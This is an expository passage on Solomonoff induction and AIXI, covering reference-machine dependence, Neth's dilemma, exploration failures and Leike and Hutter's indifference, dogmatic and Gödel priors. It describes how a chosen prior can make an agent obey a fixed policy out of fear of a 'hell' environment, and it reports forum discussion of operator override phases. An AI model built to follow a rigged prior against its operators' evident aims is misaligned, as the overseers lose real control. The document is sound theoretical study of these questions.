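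For some sequences, nearly all the prediction error that the bound allows must come early. Rathmanner and Hutter consider a sequence that repeats one picture whose complexity is about a million bits. The bound on total error is of the order of a million. After the first copy, the rest of the sequence is easy to describe given what has already come, so the bound on all future errors is small. A machine whose code for the picture is 300 bits longer can cause extra losses during the first copy, but hardly any afterwards.

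The sudden expectation of a zero is an extreme case of how every universal predictor behaves. Rathmanner and Hutter note that after $n$ ones, $M$ gives a zero a probability within a constant factor of $2^{-K(n)}$, where $K(n)$ is the complexity of the number $n$. A zero is therefore more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because 1,000,000 has a shorter description. They defend this as reasonable caution about simple numbers and point out that the probability is tiny in both cases. Which numbers count as simple depends on the machine, and on the machine in the example, 1,000 is the simplest number of all. Over a run of ones of any length, the probabilities that its predictor gives to a zero add up to at most $20\ln 2$, or about 13.9.

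### Where convergence fails

Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for any short sequence $x$ and any finite continuation $y$, some universal machine makes $y$ the predicted continuation. As in the example, that machine has a short code for a program that prints $x$ and then $y$. They add that the predictions become independent of the machine as $x$ grows longer, and that conditioning on background knowledge would make $x$ long from the start. But for any length, there is a machine on which data of that length are still short, as a sequence of a thousand ones was on the first machine above.

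As with complexities, the machines must be fixed before the sequence is chosen. Otherwise, Sterkenburg observes, the ratio between the probabilities that two priors give to a sequence can be anything. With the machines fixed, the difference between the $t$-th roots of the two probabilities for the first $t$ symbols goes to zero as $t$ grows. This is the agreement in average loss per symbol that the inequality for $M_U$ and $M_V$ expresses, and it does not imply that the predictions converge.

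On some sequences, the choice of machine never stops mattering. Sterkenburg (2018) proved in *Universal Prediction* that for any two universal predictors there are infinite sequences on which their predictions never converge with each other. His proof draws on earlier work by Hutter and Andrej Muchnik. Two predictors can disagree forever while their total losses stay within a fixed number of bits of each other, because the differences can cancel. Suppose that at odd positions one predictor gives the symbol that comes next a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.4, and that at even positions these probabilities are swapped. Their total losses never differ by more than 0.585 bits, but the probabilities they give that symbol always differ by 0.2.

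None of these exceptions is a computable sequence, because both predictors converge to the correct symbols on every computable sequence. If the data come from any computable random source, the exceptions together have probability zero. Someone who accepts that the data come from a computable process, random or not, can therefore disregard the exceptions. Without that assumption, only the bound on the losses remains. Neth regards such exceptions as a general feature of Bayesian convergence theorems, not a special weakness of Solomonoff's theory.

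The disagreement over short data is more serious in practice, since all actual data are finite. Neth notes that long-run convergence theorems do not resolve worries about short-run subjectivity. He still grants, for the sake of argument, that long-run convergence gives a desirable kind of objectivity, because he is making a different objection.

### Neth's dilemma

Two standard objections to Solomonoff's theory are that the prior depends on the machine and that no computer can calculate it. The usual answer to the second is that computable methods can approximate the prior. For example, one can stop the search for short programs after a fixed time and recover the original definition as the time limit goes to infinity. Neth argues that this answer undermines the convergence reply to the first objection.

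A usable approximation must be computable, and Neth argues that it should also be an ordinary probability measure, because an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be led into bets that guarantee a loss. Putnam's diagonal argument shows that, for any such measure, there is a computable sequence whose next bit never gets a probability above one half, so the measure gives the whole sequence probability zero. The Solomonoff priors give every computable sequence a positive probability, which is why they can dominate one another.

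Two computable approximations $p$ and $p'$ must each give probability zero to some computable sequence, but these need not be the same sequences, and $p$ may well give positive probability to one that $p'$ excludes. If it does, the condition of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem fails. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that $p$ must then give positive probability to *polarisation*, in which the total variation distance between the two measures goes to 1, its maximum, as both take in the same evidence.

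Sterkenburg's simplest illustration compares a measure $p'$ that treats every bit as a fair coin flip with a measure $p$ that is certain of an endless run of zeros. If only zeros appear, $p$ always gives the next zero a probability of one, while $p'$ gives it a probability of one half however many zeros came before. Neither measure looks much like a Solomonoff prior. But Sterkenburg points out that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to some Solomonoff predictor, because one can choose a universal machine and limits on its running time so that the machine emulates only that method within those limits.

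The two approximations may come from different machines, or from the same machine with the calculation cut off in two different ways. Neth's dilemma therefore implies that even if everyone agreed on a natural machine, their choice of approximation could still lead to a disagreement that more data would not remove.

One could try to avoid this problem by admitting only approximations that are absolutely continuous with respect to one another. They would then agree on which events have probability zero. Since each must assign probability zero to some computable sequence, all of them would rule out that sequence in advance. This assumes something about the world beyond computability, and the theory was meant to avoid such assumptions.

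A referee for the journal suggested another solution. Perhaps a person can adopt the Solomonoff prior itself and use computable approximations only to report it, as one uses decimals to report $\pi$. Neth agrees that this would solve the problem but doubts that it is possible, because a physical agent seems able to represent and act on only computable priors. Sterkenburg's chapter gives another reason for doubt. To issue a prediction by a deadline, a user must decide when to stop refining the estimate. If a computable rule makes that decision, the resulting predictor is no longer universal, and if no computable rule does, it is hard to see in what sense the universal predictor was attainable. Sterkenburg also shows that the predictions of $M$, unlike $M$ itself, cannot be approximated even from below, so a longer calculation need not give a better estimate.

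Sterkenburg addresses the dilemma and accepts its premise that two finite approximations need not converge on the same predictions, even when a computable source generates the data. Neth's argument is against the claim that one prior is universal, and he thinks it poses no problem for subjective Bayesians, who regard a prior as an expression of personal opinion.

The argument shows that agreement isn't guaranteed, but in some cases the guarantee can be restored. Two mixtures over the same list of computable hypotheses, with different positive weights, give positive probability to the same events, so they merge. One practical approximation that Rathmanner and Hutter describe, context tree weighting, averages over all models in which the next symbol depends on at most a fixed number of preceding ones. Two people who use it with the same limit but weight the models differently will end up in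 agreement. Disagreement can last only if the approximations cover different hypotheses, which can happen when they use different reference machines. If a programmer keeps only codes of up to 100 bits, "ones for ever" stays on the first toy machine's list, where its code has 10 bits, but drops off the second's, where its code has 1,000 bits.

### When a network learns the prior

Neural networks can also approximate a universal prior. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues proposed training a network to predict the output of randomly generated programs. A network that minimised its average log loss perfectly would reproduce the mixture from which the programs came, but actual training only comes close. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) examine how much of the theory still holds for such a network. They measure its imperfection by $\eta$, the expected extra log loss,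 in bits per sequence, from using the learned predictor $\rho$ instead of the mixture $\xi$ on sequences drawn from $\xi$.

Averaged over environments (here, sources of data) in proportion to their weights, the extra squared error is at most $\eta\ln 2$. For a single environment of weight $w$ it can be far greater, since the bound is of order $\log(1/w)+\eta/w$. Li and Teng construct a predictor that goes wrong only after a rare beginning, which shows that this order cannot be improved. The ones-then-zeros example fits their construction. A run of 1,001 ones has probability $2^{-20}$ under the first machine's mixture, so about one training sequence in a million begins that way. Replacing the next 1,048 predictions after such a run with probabilities of $1/2$ raises the average loss per sequence by less than 0.001 bits. In the environment that produces only ones, each of those predictions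 has a squared error of $1/2$, for a total of 524, whereas the exact mixture would make no further errors after place 1,001.

The same mechanism magnifies a change of machine. Suppose that a network learns from the mixture of machine $U$, and that we then test it on environments drawn with the weights of machine $U'$, where the complexities on the two machines differ by at most $c$ bits. An environment's weight can be up to $2^c$ times larger on the second machine because of its shorter code, and rescaling the weights to add up to one can contribute another factor of $2^c$. So no environment is more than $4^c$ times as common in the test as in training. Li and Teng's general bound for such shifts then limits the average extra squared error, compared with the ideal mixture for $U'$, to

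$$\ln 2\,\Bigl(\sqrt{2c}+\sqrt{4^c\eta}\Bigr)^2=O\bigl(c+4^c\eta\bigr).$$

With exact learning, $\eta$ is zero and only the usual term proportional to $c$ remains. Otherwise, changing the machine multiplies the approximation error by $4^c$, which is about a million when $c$ is ten bits. The table gives the bound for a few cases.

| Machine change $c$ | Exact mixture ($\eta=0$) | $\eta=10^{-6}$ bits | $\eta=10^{-3}$ bits |
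|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 bits | 14 | 21 | 941 |
| 30 bits | 42 | about $8\times10^{11}$ | about $8\times10^{14}$ |

These are upper limits on an average, and Li and Teng do not show that any pair of machines reaches them. The squared error of one prediction cannot exceed 2, so the largest figures are uninformative for sequences of realistic length. Even so, thirty bits is the sort of constant that Levin hoped for, and at that size the guarantee for a learned predictor is already useless unless the learning is almost perfect. The proofs also warrant some caution, because Li and Teng state that they developed and drafted all of them with AI tools and then checked and revised them.

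Their bounds are also limited by the obstacle behind Neth's dilemma. For a universal mixture, no computable predictor can keep $\eta$ finite over an unlimited sequence. By Putnam's argument, there is a computable sequence whose probability falls to zero under the predictor but stays above a fixed positive number under the mixture, so the expected extra loss grows without bound. The condition can therefore hold only up to some chosen length. Li and Teng's analysis of learning from finite samples uses one such length for both training and testing, and they leave predictions on longer sequences as an open problem.

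## Why can the choice matter forever for an agent that acts?

The inequality between the losses of two predictors compares them on the same string $x$. This is legitimate because a predictor sees the next symbol whatever probability it assigned to it. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 1% still finds out whether it rains. But an agent's data depend on its actions. If two agents with different reference machines choose different actions, they receive different percepts, so there is no longer a single string on which to compare them.

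Dominance still holds when an agent acts as well as predicts, and so does the bound on total log loss, whatever actions the agent takes. But this loss counts only the percepts the agent receives. A false belief about an action it never takes adds nothing to the loss, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the agent will correct the belief.

In some tasks, the agent gets the same information whatever it does. For example, if it must guess the next bit and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, it learns the bit either way. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at such tasks if it cares only about the next reward. If it looks further ahead, the choice of reference machine can matter again, because the mixture includes environments in which a guess affects later rewards.

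### Two options and a hundred steps

Suppose an agent has 100 steps left, all weighted equally, and two options. Option A gives a reward of 0.5 every time. Option B gives either 1 every time, with prior probability $p$, or 0 every time. The agent learns which by trying B once.

If the agent always chooses A, it earns 50. If it tries B first, it earns 100 when B pays. When B doesn't pay, it loses one step and earns 49.5 from A in the other 99. Trying B is therefore worthwhile only if

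$$100p+49.5(1-p)>50,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{0.5}{50.5}\approx 0.0099.$$

Suppose the first agent's reference machine gives $p=0.02$ and the second agent's gives $p=0.005$, a ratio of four, which corresponds to a code two bits longer. The first agent expects 50.51 from trying B, so it tries B. The second expects 49.75 from trying B, so it chooses A.

The second agent will never try B. Option A gives a reward of 0.5 under both hypotheses, so choosing it never moves $p$ from 0.005. The threshold for trying B is $1/(n+1)$ with $n$ steps left, so it rises over time and reaches about 0.02 when 50 steps remain. If B does give a reward of 1, the first agent gets a total of 100 and the second gets 50.

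Two predictors with these priors would make identical forecasts after observing B's payoff once, because that observation sets $p$ to 1 or 0 on both machines. If B pays, one predictor loses 5.6 bits and the other 7.6.

The second agent would try B if it had at least 200 steps. But for any fixed lifetime, some machine makes $p$ so small that the agent never tries B. A weight of $2^{-20}$ is small enough with a million steps left, and $2^{-30}$ is small enough with a billion. The constants in these exponents, 20 and 30, are of the size Levin considered acceptable.

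### What AIXI does learn

Hutter proved in 2005 that an agent of this kind learns the value of its own policy, a result known as *on-policy convergence*. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives a stronger version. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, and suppose that the mixture includes it. For any policy $\pi$,

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)\to 0\quad\text{as }t\to\infty$$

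with probability one, where $h_t$ is the history that $\pi$ has produced in $\mu$ up to step $t$. Hutter's original version established convergence only on average over histories.

The proof reuses the argument for predictors. Once we fix the policy, the agent and environment together generate a random sequence of actions and percepts. The mixture dominates the true distribution of this sequence, so by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem the total variation distance between the two tends to zero. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy's values under the two distributions differ by at most this distance.

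The result holds for any policy, but only along the history that the policy itself produces. In the example, the second agent correctly estimates from the start that always choosing A is worth 0.5 per step. It estimates that always choosing B is worth 0.005 per step, though the true value may be 1. The theorem does not guarantee that this second estimate will improve while the agent keeps choosing A. Leike stresses that on-policy convergence therefore does not imply convergence to the best policy.

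### Why optimal exploration does not remove the bias

The second agent falls into this trap even though it has already taken the value of exploration into account. Trying B gains an extra 50 with probability 0.005, an expected gain of 0.25, and loses 0.5 with probability 0.995, an expected loss of just under 0.5. A Bayes-optimal agent, meaning one that maximises expected reward under its prior, explores exactly when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. But the prior determines the expected gain. The agent uses $p$ to decide whether to try B, and only trying B could correct $p$.

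The policy is optimal on average over the hypotheses, weighted by the prior, but may not be optimal under the true hypothesis. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey of choices between two options with uncertain payoffs, lists confusing these two kinds of optimality as one of the myths of its field.

Refusing to explore can also be sensible. Leike describes a choice among $n+1$ options in which the first gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$, one of the others gives 1 and the rest give 0. An agent that searches for the best option tries about $n/2$ of them on average and gets no reward until it succeeds. If $\varepsilon$ is small, the Bayes-optimal agent takes the first option forever, never learns which option is best and loses only $\varepsilon$ per step. In the example with A and B, the agent has no way of knowing that it loses half the available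 reward by not exploring.

The problem is older than AIXI and does not require a universal prior. Statisticians call it *incomplete learning* when an optimal learner may never find out which option is best. Rothschild proved in 1974 that this can happen with two options that each either succeed or fail, and Brezzi and Lai generalised the result in 2000. According to the survey, the result holds only when the learner discounts future rewards. Kelly proved in 1981 that learning is complete without discounting.

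Leike and Hutter argue that a discounting agent such as AIXI has to start collecting rewards early, when it knows little and relies heavily on its prior. If it then explores too little, it keeps the prior's biases. They conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

### What discounting adds

Suppose the agent lives forever but gives step $t$ the weight $\gamma_t$. Should it try B now or wait one step? By waiting, it earns 0.5 now instead of an expected $p$. But if B turns out to pay nothing, the agent loses A's 0.5 on the next step instead of on this one. Trying B now is better than waiting when

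$$p>\frac{1-r}{2-r},\qquad r=\frac{\gamma_{t+1}}{\gamma_t}.$$

The usual choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_t=\gamma^t$, which makes $r$ equal $\gamma$ at every step. With $\gamma=0.99$ the threshold is 0.0099, the same as with 100 equal steps left, but it never changes. An agent with $p=0.005$ that refuses B at the first step has the same reason to refuse it at the millionth.

Leike describes such differences with the *effective horizon*, the number of steps that contain all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, it is 459 steps whatever the agent's age. Other discount functions make the agent more patient as it gets older. The table applies the threshold to four discount functions. In the first row, $r$ is 1 until the last step, so waiting never helps and the agent tries B at once or not at all.

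| Weight of step $t$ | Effective horizon | Agent with $p=0.02$ tries B | Agent with $p=0.005$ tries B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for 100 steps, then zero | shrinks to nothing | at step 1 | never |
| $0.99^t$ | stays constant | at step 1 | never |
| $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ | grows like $\sqrt t$ | at about step 640 | at about step 10,000 |
| $1/t^2$ | grows in proportion to $t$ | at step 97 | at step 397 |

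With the last two functions, both agents eventually try B, and their beliefs then agree. They wait because they start out impatient. With weights $1/t^2$, for instance, the second step counts only a quarter as much as the first.

### The ergodic exception

The last row is an instance of a general theorem. A *Markov decision process* is an environment in which the next percept depends only on the current action and the last observation, called the *state*. It is *ergodic* if no mistake is permanent. Leike requires that every policy get from any state to any other in finite expected time. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* requires only that at least one policy visit every state infinitely often. Repeated choices between options with fixed payoffs, like A and B, are the simplest case.

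Hutter proved that the value of the Bayes-optimal policy approaches the best possible value in every environment in the mixture if the mixture contains only ergodic Markov decision processes and the effective horizon grows without limit. He requires the ratio of successive discount weights, $\gamma_{t+1}/\gamma_t$, to tend to one, which is also what sends the threshold for B to zero. Weights of $1/t^2$ satisfy this condition, but geometric discounting does not.

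The proof compares the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi_\xi$ with a cruder policy $\tilde\pi$ that ignores everything that has happened so far. This policy acts at random for a while, estimates how the process works, and then does whatever is best according to the estimate. Because the horizon keeps growing, the random phase can get longer and still take up a vanishing share of the remaining weight. So the shortfall of $\tilde\pi$ from the best possible value tends to zero in every environment. Write $V^*_\nu$ for that best value and $w_\nu(h)$ for the updated weight of $\nu$ after history $h$. With all values taken after $h$,

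$$V^{*}_{\mu}-V^{\pi_\xi}_{\mu}\;\le\;\frac{1}{w_\mu(h)}\sum_{\nu}w_\nu(h)\,\bigl(V^{*}_{\nu}-V^{\tilde\pi}_{\nu}\bigr).$$

The inequality holds because $\pi_\xi$ has the highest weighted average value, so its weighted average shortfall cannot exceed that of $\tilde\pi$. The sum tends to zero and, with probability one, the updated weight of the true environment does not tend to zero, so the left side tends to zero as well.

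The reference machine matters here only through the weight $w_\mu(h)$, so a bad machine can delay success but not prevent it. The delay may be far longer than for a predictor. A longer code adds to a predictor's loss bound, but for an agent it lowers the weight and so multiplies the bound on the shortfall. With discount weights of $1/t^2$, the agent in the example first tries B at about step $2/p$, so each extra bit of code doubles the wait. For a finite class of environments and a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps, Hutter's bound on the average shortfall per step is proportional to $m^{-1/3}/w_\mu$, so ten extra bits could require a lifetime a billion times as long to give the same guarantee. Hutter did not try to find the best rate, so the increase actually needed may be smaller.

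### Why the exception does not cover AIXI

Outside the ergodic case, an agent's prior can reduce its reward forever, even after the agent has learned everything about its environment. Leike repeats an example of Hutter's in which one of two first actions leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If two reference machines give priors that slightly favor different actions, their agents choose differently. After one step both agents know the truth and hold identical beliefs, but one of them will never receive any reward. A guarantee of eventual optimality would not help that agent because, as *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out, such guarantees compare an agent with the best policy from its present position, so an agent in a trap counts as acting optimally.

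The possibility of a trap is enough to cause trouble, even if none exists. Return to options A and B with $n$ equal steps left, and add a third hypothesis, with prior probability $q$, that choosing B even once reduces all later rewards to zero. Trying B is now worthwhile only if

$$n(p-q)>1-p-q.$$

If $q$ is at least as large as $p$, no lifetime is long enough for the agent to try B. An agent with $p=0.02$ and $q=0.03$ will choose A forever, even if both options are safe.

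Hutter's theorem requires every environment in the mixture to be ergodic, not just the true one. AIXI's mixture contains every lower semicomputable environment, including those with traps, and the reference machine determines how much weight the traps get. The dogmatic prior comes from choosing a reference machine that gives a large weight to an environment that punishes every departure from a given policy.

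## How badly can AIXI behave on a deliberately bad machine?

To build such a machine, a designer has to raise the weight of one environment and still end up with a universal prior. Leike and Hutter begin with a lemma that makes this easy. Take any universal mixture $\xi$, any lower semicomputable environment $\rho$, and rational numbers $q>0$ and $q'\ge 0$ that add up to at most one. Then

$$\xi'=q\,\xi+q'\rho$$

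is also a universal mixture. The proof only has to check the weights. An environment with weight $w_\nu$ in $\xi$ has weight $q\,w_\nu$ in $\xi'$, and $\rho$ gets an extra $q'$. Every weight is still positive, the total is still at most one, and a program can still approximate the weights from below. The definition has no other conditions.

Wood and colleagues showed that every universal mixture is the prior of some universal machine, so a designer who has the mixture can also find a machine that produces it. For example, if $q$ and $q'$ are both one half, the new machine first reads one bit. After a 0 it treats the rest of its input as a program for the old machine, and after a 1 it runs $\rho$. The designer changes only the weights and adds no new hypothesis, because a universal mixture already contains every lower semicomputable environment.

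Averaging over all universal machines instead of choosing one does not rule out bad priors. Young proved for sequence prediction that a weighted average of all universal mixtures is itself a universal mixture, and that every universal mixture is an average of this kind. The bad priors are therefore among the possible averages, and we still have to choose the weights. The proof only regroups and reweights lists of hypotheses, so it should also work for environments.

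### A machine on which no action matters

Leike and Hutter's first bad prior is the *indifference prior*. Suppose that the agent has a finite lifetime of $m$ steps and two possible actions, 0 and 1. Let $U$ be an ordinary universal machine. The new machine $U'$ reads $m$ extra bits, $s_1,\dots,s_m$, before the program $p$, and uses them to scramble the agent's actions:

$$U'(s_{1:m}\,p,\;a_{1:t})=U(p,\;a_{1:t}\oplus s_{1:t}).$$

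The symbol $\oplus$ means that the machine swaps action $a_k$ for the other action whenever $s_k=1$. After step $m$ it leaves the actions unchanged. $U'$ is universal because any program for $U$, prefixed with $m$ zeros, does the same thing on $U'$.

The prior comes from feeding $U'$ with coin flips, so each of the $2^m$ scrambling strings has probability $2^{-m}$. Hence

$$\xi'(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})=\sum_{s}2^{-m}\,\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}\oplus s)=2^{-m}\sum_{b}\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,b),$$

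where $s$ and $b$ both run over all strings of $m$ bits. The second step works because, whatever the actions are, $a_{1:m}\oplus s$ takes every possible value exactly once as $s$ varies. The actions have dropped out of the right-hand side, so the first $m$ percepts do not depend on them. Rewards after step $m$ do not count, and every policy therefore has the same value. With more than two actions, the same proof works if the machine shifts the actions around a cycle instead of swapping them.

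Suppose an environment pays 1 for action 1 and nothing for action 0. On $U'$, a coin flip at each step decides whether the two actions are swapped, so each has an expected reward of one half. Experience does not help. Even if action 1 has paid and action 0 has not throughout the first hundred steps, an agent with this prior attributes the pattern to chance in the first hundred scrambling bits, which carry no information about bit 101.

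All policies are then optimal, and what AIXI does depends only on how it breaks ties. If its rule is to take the first action on the list, it takes that action at every step.

The construction needs a finite lifetime and a machine made for that lifetime. If the lifetime grows and the machine stays the same, the actions count normally from step $m+1$. The machine also has no program of $m$ bits or fewer, which Leike and Hutter consider unnatural. They point out that a predictor has the same trouble. The number of wrong predictions it makes on a computable sequence is at most about the complexity of the sequence, but if no program is shorter than $m$ bits, this bound allows a mistake at each of the first $m$ steps.

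### A machine that punishes disobedience

The *dogmatic prior* also works for infinite lifetimes, and it makes AIXI follow a chosen policy. The construction starts with any computable policy $\pi$, any universal mixture $\xi$ and a small number $\varepsilon>0$. It uses an environment $\nu$ that produces percepts with exactly the probabilities of $\xi$ as long as every action is the one $\pi$ prescribes. From the first departure onwards, $\nu$ produces an empty observation and a reward of 0 at every step, which Leike and Hutter call "hell". The policy must be computable so that a program for $\nu$ can recognise a departure.

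By the lemma,

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

is a universal mixture. Its weights add up to less than one, and after scaling them to a total of one they are

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\ \text{for }\nu\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\ \text{for }\xi.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ these are about 0.990 and 0.0099, which puts the odds at 100 to 1 in favour of hell.

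While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign the same probability to every percept, so the evidence never changes these odds, which are still 100 to 1 after a million steps.

Now compare obeying with departing after a history $h$ in which the agent has always obeyed. If it goes on obeying, $\nu$ and $\xi$ agree about its future, so the value of obeying is simply $V^\pi_\xi(h)$. If it departs, it gets nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so the value of departing satisfies

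$$V_{\xi'}(\text{depart})\;\le\;\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1\;<\;\varepsilon.$$

Whenever $V^\pi_\xi(h)>\varepsilon$, the action of $\pi$ is therefore the only optimal one. If $\varepsilon=0.01$, deviating from $\pi$ is worth at most 0.0099, so AIXI follows $\pi$ even if $\pi$ earns only 2% of the maximum possible reward and another action would lead to 100% under $\xi$.

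With option B, a long enough future made a trial worthwhile. Here even a long future doesn't make a trial worthwhile, because hell would last as long as the benefit of a successful departure.

It matters that $\nu$ copies $\xi$ instead of making its own predictions. The LessWrong forum discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* began with a simplified example in which hell pays a small fixed reward for the output 0. One reader objected that the agent would soon notice that it was not receiving this reward and conclude that it was somewhere else. The reader proposed instead an agent that prints "I am stupid" over and over, with a hell that is indistinguishable from the ordinary prior until the agent prints anything else.

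The agent can still stop following the policy, but only if it expects the policy to yield a reward of $\varepsilon$ or less. By on-policy convergence, its expectations about its own policy become accurate over time, so they will eventually fall below $\varepsilon$ if an operator withholds all reward. The same reader doubted that this would always work in practice, because a few accidental rewards, caused by cosmic rays for instance, could keep the agent following the policy if $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

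In his thesis, Leike proves the theorem in a second way, which does not need $\xi$ to be one of the environments in the mixture. Every environment $\nu$ gets a twin $\rho_\nu$ that behaves like $\nu$ until the first departure and pays nothing afterwards. Each environment keeps a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its old weight and passes the remaining $1-\varepsilon$ to its twin. If $\rho$ is the mixture of the twins under the old weights, the new mixture is

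$$\xi'=\varepsilon\,\xi+(1-\varepsilon)\,\rho .$$

In this version, an agent that obeys the chosen policy can learn exactly how its environment responds to that policy. It will still consider the environment's twin 99 times as probable as the environment itself (for $\varepsilon=0.01$), because the data it sees support both equally.

The construction works with any set of environments that contains the twins, so it doesn't require a universal prior. Leike concludes that freely reweighting the mixture can give a dogmatic prior to any Bayesian agent whose mixture includes environments with irreversible mistakes. This is consistent with Hutter's theorem about ergodic environments, because an ergodic environment's twin contains a trap and so falls outside his mixtures.

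### Which policies AIXI can imitate

The theorem leaves a gap, since AIXI may stop obeying when its expected reward falls below $\varepsilon$. Leike and Hutter close most of it with a corollary. For any computable policy $\pi$ and any $\varepsilon>0$, there is a universal mixture $\xi'$ whose optimal policy $\pi^*_{\xi'}$ satisfies

$$\left|V^{\pi^*_{\xi'}}_{\mu}-V^{\pi}_{\mu}\right|<\varepsilon\quad\text{in every environment }\mu,$$

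computable or not.

Let $k$ be the effective horizon, which is 459 steps for a discount factor of 0.99 and $\varepsilon=0.01$. There are only finitely many histories of at most $k$ steps, because the action and percept sets are finite. After each of these histories, the policy has a positive expected reward under $\xi$, since $\xi$ always gives some probability to rewards starting soon. Let $\varepsilon'$ be smaller than the least of these expected rewards, and build the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon'$. AIXI then follows the policy for the first $k$ steps whatever happens, and because of discounting, nothing it does afterwards can change its value by as much as $\varepsilon$.

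"Do nothing" is a computable policy, so some reference machine makes AIXI idle. In an environment that gives reward 1 for each step on which the agent moves and 0 otherwise, this AIXI has a value below 0.01. It may well start to move at step 460, but by then it has missed more than 99% of the available reward. Idleness also scores within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum on the intelligence scale defined by such a prior.

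For AIXI to obey the policy under all circumstances, $\varepsilon'$ must be far smaller than 0.01. The mixture $\xi$ includes an environment that emits random percepts for $t$ steps and then gives reward 1 forever. If there are four possible percepts, this environment assigns probability $4^{-t}$ to each history of $t$ percepts, so after any such history the expected reward is at least a constant times $4^{-t}$. By this rough estimate, an $\varepsilon'$ of about $2^{-918}$ times that constant is small enough for 459 steps. In an environment where the policy earns more than 1% of the maximum reward, AIXI's expected reward usually stays above 0.01, so $\varepsilon=0.01$ is small enough.

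With a finite lifetime, a suitable reference machine can make AIXI follow any policy exactly, even an incomputable one. Only the policy's actions during the lifetime matter, and a program can store these in a lookup table. With four percepts and a lifetime of ten steps, the table needs 349,525 entries, one for each sequence of up to nine percepts. The dogmatic prior for this table makes the policy's actions the only optimal ones. This construction uses a different machine for each policy, whereas the indifference prior makes all policies optimal on a single machine.

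### Guessing two bits out of three wrong

Leike and Hutter apply the theorem to the task of guessing the next bit of a sequence, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess and 0 otherwise. A policy that guesses every third bit correctly and the others wrongly earns an average reward of 1/3. This is well above $\varepsilon$, so AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior follows that policy forever, even though guessing at random would earn an average of 1/2.

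If the sequence consists only of ones, the policy repeatedly guesses 0, 0, 1. AIXI soon becomes almost certain that the next bit will be a one. It still guesses 0 two times out of three, because it assigns 99% probability to the hypothesis that guessing 1 at the wrong moment would end all rewards.

An agent that cares only about the next reward escapes. At a step where the policy guesses wrong, the agent expects practically no reward for obeying, but up to 0.0099 for guessing right, because a small share of its prior is on there being no hell. It therefore deviates and receives a reward of 1. The hell environment had ruled out that reward, so the agent stops believing in that environment after one step. An agent with a longer horizon never deviates, because it also counts the rewards it expects from the policy's later correct guesses.

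The escape depends on the sequence being predictable. Suppose instead that the bits are random, 60% of them are ones, and the policy always guesses 0. Obeying the policy then earns 0.4 per step on average, and departing from it is still worth less than 0.01. The inequality in the proof holds for any horizon, including one step, so the agent keeps making the worse guess.

AIXI has the same weakness in other tasks. Leike and Hutter note that when AIXI chooses between options with uncertain rewards, a dogmatic prior can make it stick to any option whose expected reward isn't zero. They also note that in a Markov decision process, such a prior can keep AIXI in any loop that gives some reward.

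### The agent that stays in the corner

The effect also appears in a simulation. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes a program that runs small, approximate versions of AIXI in a web browser. Its standard test world is a ten-by-ten grid with a single dispenser, which gives 100 points three times out of four. The agent starts in a corner and plans by sampling possible futures, typically six steps ahead. A run typically lasts 200 steps.

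One experiment in *AIXIjs* used a prior that gave the squares next to the agent a high probability, but not certainty, of being traps. An agent in a trap loses 5 points per step forever, while an agent waiting in the corner loses 1. The agent never moved and collected no positive reward, although the world contained no traps.

The prior in this experiment is cruder than Leike and Hutter's. It is a mixture over a short list of grid worlds, and the punishment is for entering particular squares rather than for any departure from a policy. The mechanism is the same, because the agent could learn that a square is safe only by stepping onto it.

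A participant in the LessWrong discussion proposed a learning phase, in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it try things until it no longer believes in hell. One forced departure is enough to remove that belief under the dogmatic prior as Leike and Hutter define it. Another participant replied that nobody would know when to stop. The prior could give a large weight to a world exactly like ours except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun, and no training phase would test that. A designer who knows the length of the training phase can also write an environment in which departures have no effect until the phase ends and every later one is punished. Since $\nu$ then matches $\xi$ throughout the training, the training leaves the odds at 100 to 1.

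*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends making exploration part of the agent itself, for example by *Thompson sampling*. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. With Leike's twins and $\varepsilon=0.01$, roughly one draw in a hundred is an environment without a hell, and the agent then has no reason to obey. This agent is not AIXI, because it does not maximise expected reward under its prior.

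### The Gödel prior

Leike's thesis adds a third bad machine, aimed at *AIXItl*, a computable approximation to AIXI that Hutter designed. AIXItl chooses among programs of at most $l$ bits and runs each for at most $t$ steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and a number meant to be a lower bound on its policy's expected reward. AIXItl accepts a program only with a proof of limited length, in some fixed formal system, that these numbers are never too high. At every step it takes the action of the accepted program with the highest number.

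Leike uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, as the formal system. His machine $U'$ first spends some time searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If it finds one, it outputs 2, an impossible value because values never exceed 1. Otherwise it does what $U$ does. Assuming Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, and $U'$ gives the same output as $U$ on every input.

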